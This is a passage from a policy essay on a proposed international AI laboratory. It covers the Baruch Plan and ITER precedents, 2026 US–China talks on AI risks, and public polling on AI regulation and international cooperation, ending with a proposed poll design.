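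The closest precedent for a laboratory with binding limits is the Baruch Plan. On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a revised version of the Acheson–Lilienthal proposals. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

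The disagreement was largely about the order of steps. The leading country wanted to keep its lead until everyone else was subject to controls, and its rival suspected that the controls would make the lead permanent. A treaty that froze frontier AI development today, with America ahead, would give China the same reason for suspicion.

The fusion project ITER shows that rivals can build a laboratory together when nobody has to give anything up. Mikhail Gorbachev proposed the collaboration to Ronald Reagan at their Geneva summit in November 1985. The United States left the project in the late 1990s and returned in 2003. The seven members, which include the United States, Russia, China and the European Union, did not sign the treaty until November 2006. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research will begin in 2034, nearly half a century after the summit. Russia has remained a member throughout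 its war in Ukraine.

ITER's members may run their own fusion programmes, and several do. Fusion had no commercial product to protect, so members gave up little by sharing. AI has had valuable products for years, and a joint project as slow as ITER would be irrelevant long before it opened.

### Whether the United States and China would join

The two countries hold about 90 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Abecassis and colleagues' figures. If both stayed out, a treaty that bound every other country could still fail to cover most frontier development.

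Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times in 2026 and agreed on a little more each time. After their May summit in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors, and China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a dialogue between the governments, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). In Washington in September, they agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

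*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that before the third meeting, in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. This exchange is the part of the talks closest to a shared safety research laboratory. It would need no joint building and no limit on either country's companies, which is presumably why both governments can consider it.

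Trump remains opposed to anything stronger. On 19 November he told leaders in Shenzhen that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management, but that the United States would not allow others to control or stifle it. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "globalist regulation", but Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) uses "robust" instead. The first wording would leave room for strict American rules, perhaps applied by a coalition that America led, while the second would leave very little.

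The same day, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent later added that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military decision that used AI. That is a red line of a sort, but it covers the military use of AI rather than its development. AsiaOne's account mentions no inspectors.

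China's public position is more favourable to international institutions. In September its foreign ministry called for a global system of AI governance centred on the United Nations and said it was willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi asked for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China is behind in chips, so it has obvious reasons to like a forum where every state has a voice and the leading country might have to slow down.

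It is less clear what China would give up. According to an analysis from Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at a Beijing university, China had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue, which left the United States to propose many of the topics. The Carnegie Endowment says that at the first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who wanted export controls lifted.

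Both governments are making it harder to pool technology. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China had already drafted its own export controls on AI technologies in October. A joint frontier laboratory would need exemptions from both sets of rules before it could house both countries' models.

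This evidence suggests that neither China nor the United States would join a laboratory with exclusive rights to frontier AI. China might well join a UN research body that imposed no limits, and the United States might join a coalition it controlled, such as Forethought's Intelsat for AGI, though Trump has not proposed one. The most likely founders of a truly shared laboratory are the bridge powers and European states, which have the least power to impose limits on anyone else.

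A narrow project on testing looks more promising. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren concluded from earlier examples, including talks between the US and Chinese navies, that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. Shared tests for whether a model can help make a biological weapon would meet all these conditions, because neither government wants terrorists to get such help. A future inspectorate could also use the tests.

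### What would settle the question

An agreement between the United States and China would be the clearest evidence of whether limits depend on a shared laboratory. It would have to set a numerical limit on training runs and let foreign inspectors into each country's largest data centres. If the two governments signed it before any shared laboratory existed, the critics would be right that limits do not depend on having one. If talks on limits kept failing and then succeeded once a joint project was on offer, the laboratory's supporters would have the better case. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. So far they have agreed to exchange warnings and talk about risks, but not to limit training.

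A simpler test of whether a laboratory helps without such an agreement would be for a public laboratory to publish a safety method with a known drawback, such as a 5 per cent loss of performance or a two-month delay before release. Observers would then count how many leading developers adopted it within a year without being legally required to. Moonshot's decision to give up some of its model's hacking skill suggests that a company will accept a small drawback. If most developers accepted a substantial one, a shared laboratory could do a great deal of good without binding limits. If they adopted only methods with no drawbacks, governments would have to require the rest.

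## What polls show about public support for an international AI laboratory

No known poll has asked people to choose between an international laboratory devoted to AI safety and a general research cooperative, though an obscure or non-English survey may have done so. The better-known surveys cover related matters, such as whom people trust with AI and whether governments should regulate it. Polling on AI in general is extensive. A database that Brookings describes holds about 1,800 questions on AI from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023.

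Petitions, such as LAION's on openPetition, are a poor substitute for polls. The signatories were self-selected and had no option to back a safety laboratory instead, so the number of signatures does not show what share of the public would support the idea.

### Whom people trust to develop or run AI

One older survey did mention CERN by name. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported on this 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, which was funded by the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund and the foundation Good Ventures. According to the questionnaire in GovAI's *Appendix B*, respondents rated their confidence in various bodies "to develop AI in the best interests of the public", including "an international research organization (e.g., CERN)". Respondents who hovered over the name could read that CERN operates the world's largest particle physics laboratory.

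Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) reported that Americans had the most confidence in university researchers and the US military. About half had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in each, and an organisation like CERN ranked below both. The military's high score suggests that CERN's ban on military work, which many Europeans see as one of its attractions, might not win an AI laboratory much extra support in the United States.

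This result deserves only modest weight. Each respondent rated five of the 15 bodies, chosen at random, so only about 670 people gave a view on the international research organisation. They answered about four years before ChatGPT appeared. The question was also about developing AI for the public good, which could describe a joint frontier laboratory or a general research cooperative, but not a laboratory that only studies safety.

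*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a later survey of 2,000 adults on RAND's American Life Panel, conducted in March and April 2025 and weighted to match the US population. When asked how important it was for somebody to monitor the most capable AI systems, 78 per cent of respondents gave a rating of six or more out of ten, and 48 per cent gave a ten. The survey then asked whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Respondents could pick a foreign government, a multinational partnership, a public-private partnership, private firms, the US government, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above".

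"None of the above" was the most popular answer. Sargent and colleagues treat it as having no opinion, but some of these people may have held the firm opinion that nobody on the list was trustworthy. More than half of those who did choose an option picked one of the two partnerships, but the partnerships' share of the whole sample was smaller. If 30 per cent of the sample had chosen "none of the above", for example, just over half of the rest would be about 36 per cent of the sample, and multinational partnerships would have only part of that.

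Sargent and colleagues had a CERN for AI in mind as one type of multinational arrangement, but respondents saw only the words "a multinational partnership", which might have made them think of NATO or a joint venture between companies. The question is still more relevant than most poll questions because it asks about operating AI, which a joint frontier laboratory would do, unlike an inspectorate.

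The survey also gives some idea of who favours multinational bodies. Sargent and colleagues used a regression to estimate the link between each factor and people's choices, holding the other factors constant. Each extra point on the monitoring scale went with about 23 per cent higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". Households earning $50,000 or more had over twice the odds of those earning under $25,000. Concern about China leading in AI was common, with 72 per cent of respondents rating theirs at six or more. People with this concern were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, but no more likely to choose a multinational partnership. A laboratory that included China would presumably find this group the hardest to win over.

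Supporters of an international body are most likely to cite the 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which has itself proposed a single facility for training frontier models. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette questioned 2,000 American adults by text message and through online panels between 29 September and 5 October. Respondents were asked "who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI", and international scientific organisations came first, ahead of national regulators, independent scientific organisations and technology companies.

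The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) calls national agencies "a very close second" and says that the two kinds of scientific organisation together had the support of about half of adults. The order depended on how much respondents knew about what AI can already do, which Bryson Gillette tested. The 24 per cent with the highest scores put international scientific organisations first, while the 15 per cent with the lowest scores put technology companies first. The large middle group preferred national regulators when the question was about superhuman AI.

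A body that determines whether and how to develop AI could be a licensing authority that is run by scientists but does no research. The survey therefore shows that Americans like the idea of an international scientific organisation, which should help any of the three kinds of laboratory, but it gives no basis for choosing between them.

### Support for rules

Most other polls are about rules for AI, and the results are usually lopsided. In October 2023 YouGov polled British voters for ControlAI, a campaign group whose founder, Andrea Miotti, co-wrote the MAGIC proposal. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports that 78 per cent supported a global watchdog to regulate AI and 8 per cent opposed it. Support was 85 per cent among people who had voted to remain in the European Union and 81 per cent among those who had voted to leave, so dislike of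 the EU did not carry over to the proposed watchdog. The announcement gives neither the exact question nor the sample size.

YouGov ran another poll for the group on 16 and 17 January 2025, with 2,344 British adults. According to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 82 per cent supported compulsory testing of advanced models by Britain's AI safety institute, and 74 per cent wanted the institute to become a regulator. Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Deltapoll surveyed nine countries for a British government body, including Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* (2023) reports widespread support for safety testing.

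These results are the most encouraging for a safety research laboratory, because testing models would be one of its main jobs. But people who want tests may not want a new international institution to run them, since national institutes and METR already test models.

Support falls when a question mentions the drawbacks of working with other countries. The AI Policy Institute, an American research and polling group, questioned 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Respondents read that supporters think AI's dangers cross borders and that coordination with allies would stop companies moving to countries with weaker rules. They also read that opponents fear foreign influence over American companies and a loss of ground to China. The survey then asked whether they supported the United States "working with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI".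 Of the respondents, 55 per cent supported this, 26 per cent opposed it and 19 per cent were unsure.

A month earlier, in a poll for Fox News (2026), 1,002 registered voters were given a choice between the United States coordinating with other countries on AI regulation and acting independently. Coordination was chosen by 51 per cent and independence by 49 per cent. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and six in ten Republicans chose independence. Support for cooperation was similar in the two polls, but far more people chose independence in this one than opposed cooperation in the other. An American government that joined a shared laboratory could expect considerable resistance once its opponents had described an alternative.

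Most respondents probably took "other countries" in these questions to mean allies. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 64 per cent also supported restrictions on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries. Such restrictions would be compatible with Forethought's Intelsat for AGI, which leaves China out, but much less so with a laboratory that pooled American and Chinese models.

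Support for regulation can even count against a laboratory. YouGov polled 1,118 American voters for the AI Policy Institute in September 2023. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reported that 63 per cent wanted regulation to prevent anyone from ever achieving superintelligence. A joint frontier laboratory might build it, although supporters would say this was the safest way to do so. People who want superintelligence prevented should find it easier to accept a laboratory that studies safety and builds no frontier models, but this is a guess, since nobody asked them.

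### Support for public research and shared machines

Fewer polls cover research spending, and they show less support. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023) reports a survey of 2,003 adults by the British research company Public First, conducted between 8 and 14 March 2023. In that survey, 62 per cent supported a new agency to regulate AI models, 42 per cent wanted more government funding for AI research, and 20 per cent wanted a ban on new research.

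The 42 per cent is some support for the idea behind a general research cooperative, that governments should pay for AI research. The question covered all kinds of AI research, including safety, but did not mention sharing the work or the cost with other countries, or what else the money could buy. *AI Safety Paper* (Dupont, 2023) reports that when Public First asked people that year to choose the three issues on which politicians should do more, 4 per cent picked regulating new technologies such as AI and 50 per cent picked hospital waiting lists. About as few people picked speeding up scientific progress as picked regulating new technologies. Either laboratory would be competing for money with things that voters care about far more.

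CERN provides the best evidence on whether people will pay for a shared scientific machine. It is planning a larger particle collider, and researchers asked 10,448 people in nine countries, including some that are not CERN members, what they would be willing to contribute. About 66 per cent supported the project, meaning they would pay something. The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) also reports that people in CERN's member states valued the project at more than CERN's annual operating budget of 1.4 billion Swiss francs.

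These payments were hypothetical, and people tend to offer more when they won't have to pay. The amounts would also not cover every kind of AI laboratory. The Centre for Future Generations wanted €10–12 billion a year for a European frontier laboratory, roughly seven or eight times CERN's budget. The cost of a safety research laboratory or a modest cooperative would be much closer to what people said they would pay.

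Few people fear that particle physics will take their jobs or escape human control, and no company sells a product that rivals a collider. These differences could make some people more willing to pay for AI research, because it could protect them, and others less willing, because they think companies should bear the cost. EPJ's *Identifying origins of anti-science sentiments for large-scale research projects* traces negative views of the collider to mistrust of science and of publicly funded projects. People with those views would probably object to any of the three laboratories.

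Only 41 per cent of respondents to the collider survey knew of CERN and its mission, but more than 80 per cent said that its research advances our understanding of the universe and helps to improve the quality of life. If both figures describe the whole sample, about two in five people praised CERN's research without knowing of the institution and its mission. A pollster who simply asked about a "CERN for AI" might get the same sort of polite approval.

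### How much the question changes the answer

Two Public First polls found very different levels of belief in human-level AI. One asked respondents to select all the technologies they thought likely within 30 years, and 43 per cent selected a computer program as intelligent as a human. Another asked directly whether this was likely, and 72 per cent said yes. Dupont and colleagues explain elsewhere that such lists give low figures because people do not always tick everything they agree with. The polls had different respondents, but chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap of 29 points. Even if one poll had questioned 2,000 people and the other only 500, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about five points.

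The research group Rethink Priorities (2023) repeated other pollsters' questions with small changes to check their results. Its online poll of 2,444 American adults in April 2023 found 51 per cent support for a pause on some AI research, while YouGov had found 58 to 61 per cent. In one version of its question, YouGov mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for the pause, whereas Rethink Priorities said only that "some" had and added that others disagreed.

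It found much larger differences in a Monmouth University poll, as the table shows. The table also includes two comparisons from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that kept the policy the same but changed the alternative.

| Opinion | One version | Another version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 9% (Monmouth) | 48% (Rethink Priorities) | 39 points |
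| An agency should regulate AI as the US regulates drugs | 55% (Monmouth) | 70% (Rethink Priorities) | 15 points |
| Ban AI more powerful than today's | 63%, if the alternative is no regulation | 21%, if the alternative is required safeguards | 42 points |
| Ban a local data centre | 57%, if the alternative is a centre with no AI rules | 38%, if the alternative is a centre with safeguards | 19 points |

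Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have frightened people. Rethink Priorities also offered more degrees of good and harm as answers, so fewer respondents chose the middle. It could not say which difference mattered more, because both changed at once.

The AI Policy Institute's respondents seem to have preferred safeguards to a ban and a ban to nothing, so their answers were consistent. Support for a laboratory would probably depend on the alternative in the same way, and a single figure for support would mean little unless the alternative was stated. Most people might choose a safety laboratory over leaving everything to companies, but fewer would choose it over a strong regulator, and fewer still over shorter hospital waiting lists.

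Some respondents contradict themselves. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 52 per cent of people who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development of advanced AI, but even more supported slow, heavily regulated development. Since both approaches had majority support, some people must have supported both. People who answer questions one at a time can agree with each proposal that sounds reasonable, so if respondents were asked about the safety laboratory and the cooperative separately, large majorities might well support both.

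### What the margin of error covers

Pollsters usually publish a margin of error, which describes how far a result might be from the truth because the poll questioned a sample instead of everyone. For a simple random sample, the margin at the usual 95 per cent level is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of respondents giving a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. The margin is widest when p is one half, where it is 3.1 percentage points for 1,007 respondents. If the true figure were 50 per cent, the results of about 95 out of 100 such polls would fall between 46.9 and 53.1 per cent.

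Suppose the pollster splits those 1,007 people into two random halves to test two wordings. Each half has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. The difference between the halves has a larger margin, 6.2 points, because both results could be off. A five-point gap between the two wordings could therefore easily be due to chance, even though it is larger than the margin for the whole poll.

The AI Policy Institute gives a margin of error of ±4.2 points for full-sample results at the 95 per cent level, although the formula produces only ±3.1. The institute does not say how it calculated its figure, but weighting probably explains the difference. Counting some people's answers more heavily to make the sample resemble the electorate makes the results less precise. A simple random sample of about 540 people would have the same 4.2-point margin. On that basis, the margin for comparing two halves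 of the institute's sample would be about 8.4 points.

Given these margins, the 55 per cent support the institute found for shared standards could be anywhere from about 51 to 59 per cent, probably a narrow majority. Supporters clearly outnumber opponents. The six-point gap between Democrats (55 per cent) and Republicans (49 per cent) could be chance, since each party had only about 350 respondents and the margin on the difference would be around ten points. The 20-point gap between the parties in the Fox News poll is too large to be chance.

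Bryson Gillette's margin of error of ±2.2 points is what the standard formula gives for a simple random sample of 2,000 people, so it seems to make no allowance for weighting. Even without that allowance, the margin is wide enough to leave doubt about whether international scientific organisations ranked ahead of national regulators, which came a very close second.

None of these margins covers errors unrelated to sample size. The AI Policy Institute's respondents had signed up to take online surveys and may differ from other voters in ways that weighting does not fix, such as being more comfortable with computers. The institute had YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results, but YouGov also relies on a panel of volunteers. Fox News avoided this problem by drawing its sample at random from a list of registered voters, but its poll still has the related problem that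 many people refuse to take part.

### How firmly people hold these views

Rethink Priorities warned that questions on an unfamiliar subject may produce "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot. Its own poll gave some reason for this concern, since majorities supported a pause and a regulator, but 72 per cent of adults said that in daily life they worried about AI's harmful effects only a little or not at all.

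Three years later, many Americans still took the danger seriously without treating it as urgent. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) described a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Such voters might approve of a safety laboratory if asked, but not notice whether their government had built one.

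The polls give governments little reason to think the public would stop them from founding a modest laboratory of either kind. But weak opinions can change quickly, so governments should not count on the support lasting if the laboratory became expensive, suffered a serious accident or turned into a party issue.

### A poll that would decide the matter

A useful poll would have to describe both laboratories, since few people know enough about CERN to guess what an AI version would do. It should also make respondents think about the drawbacks. A University of Maryland survey did this for lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human choosing each target. Respondents judged arguments for and against a treaty to ban such weapons before giving their own view. Between 60 and 64 per cent found the opposing arguments convincing, and between 74 and 81 per cent the supporting ones. Afterwards,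 74 per cent wanted the United States to work for a treaty and an international agency to enforce it. This is better evidence than a one-line question would give, because most respondents had seen some merit in the case against the treaty.

For the AI laboratories, the descriptions would need to be about equally long and equally attractive. "Safety" is a difficult word to vote against, so the text should explain the work without relying on the label. Something like this might do:

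| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| What it would do | Scientists from several countries would test companies' AI systems and look for ways to prevent them from causing harm | Scientists from several countries would share computers and AI systems for research in medicine, energy and other fields |
| Argument for | Companies do too little of this work, because most of the benefit goes to other people | Universities cannot afford the equipment, and companies study mainly what will make money |
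| Argument against | Companies could refuse to cooperate or ignore what it found | Some people could misuse the AI systems it shared |

Respondents would choose A, B, "neither" or "not sure". Offering "neither" and "not sure" as separate answers would avoid the ambiguity in RAND's "none of the above". The order of the laboratories would vary at random, because some people pick whichever comes first.

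The pollster would then divide the sample at random in three separate ways:

- Half would read that either laboratory would cost €200 million a year, about what EFAI has in cash, and half that it would cost €2 billion. For the European Union, this is about 44 cents or €4.40 per resident.
- Half would see the arguments for and against, and half only the descriptions of the work.
- Half would read that the laboratory would follow the example of CERN, and half would see no mention of CERN.

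Public First's comparison lacked random assignment, which makes the two halves alike apart from chance, so a large gap between them must come from the wording. The pollster divided the whole sample each time, so it could test all three without questioning three times as many people.

The sample would still have to be bigger than usual. A pollster needs a simple random sample of about 3,100 respondents to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true five-point difference between two halves of the sample. If weighting reduced precision as much as it appears to have done for the AI Policy Institute, the number would be about 5,800. The pollster would need a sample of this size in each country that might join, because an average across Europe could hide a German majority for one laboratory and an Italian majority for the other.

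A joint frontier laboratory would need a separate test, because it could not run on €2 billion a year and offering it at that price would be misleading. Another sample of respondents could choose between a frontier laboratory and a research cooperative, each costing €10 billion a year, or about €22 per resident of the European Union. They would have to see the argument that the frontier laboratory might speed up the AI race, as well as the argument that it might build advanced AI more carefully than companies do.

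The pollster should ask some of the same people the same question again two weeks later. If many of them change their answers without having heard anything new, their first answers were probably pseudo-opinions. The sponsor should be an organisation that has not campaigned for either laboratory. It should announce in advance how it will interpret the results, then publish all of them.

Governments could fairly say that the public preferred one laboratory if it led clearly at both prices, with and without the arguments and CERN's name, and if most people gave the same answer when asked again. If a different laboratory led at the higher price or without CERN's name, governments would have to choose the mandate on other grounds.
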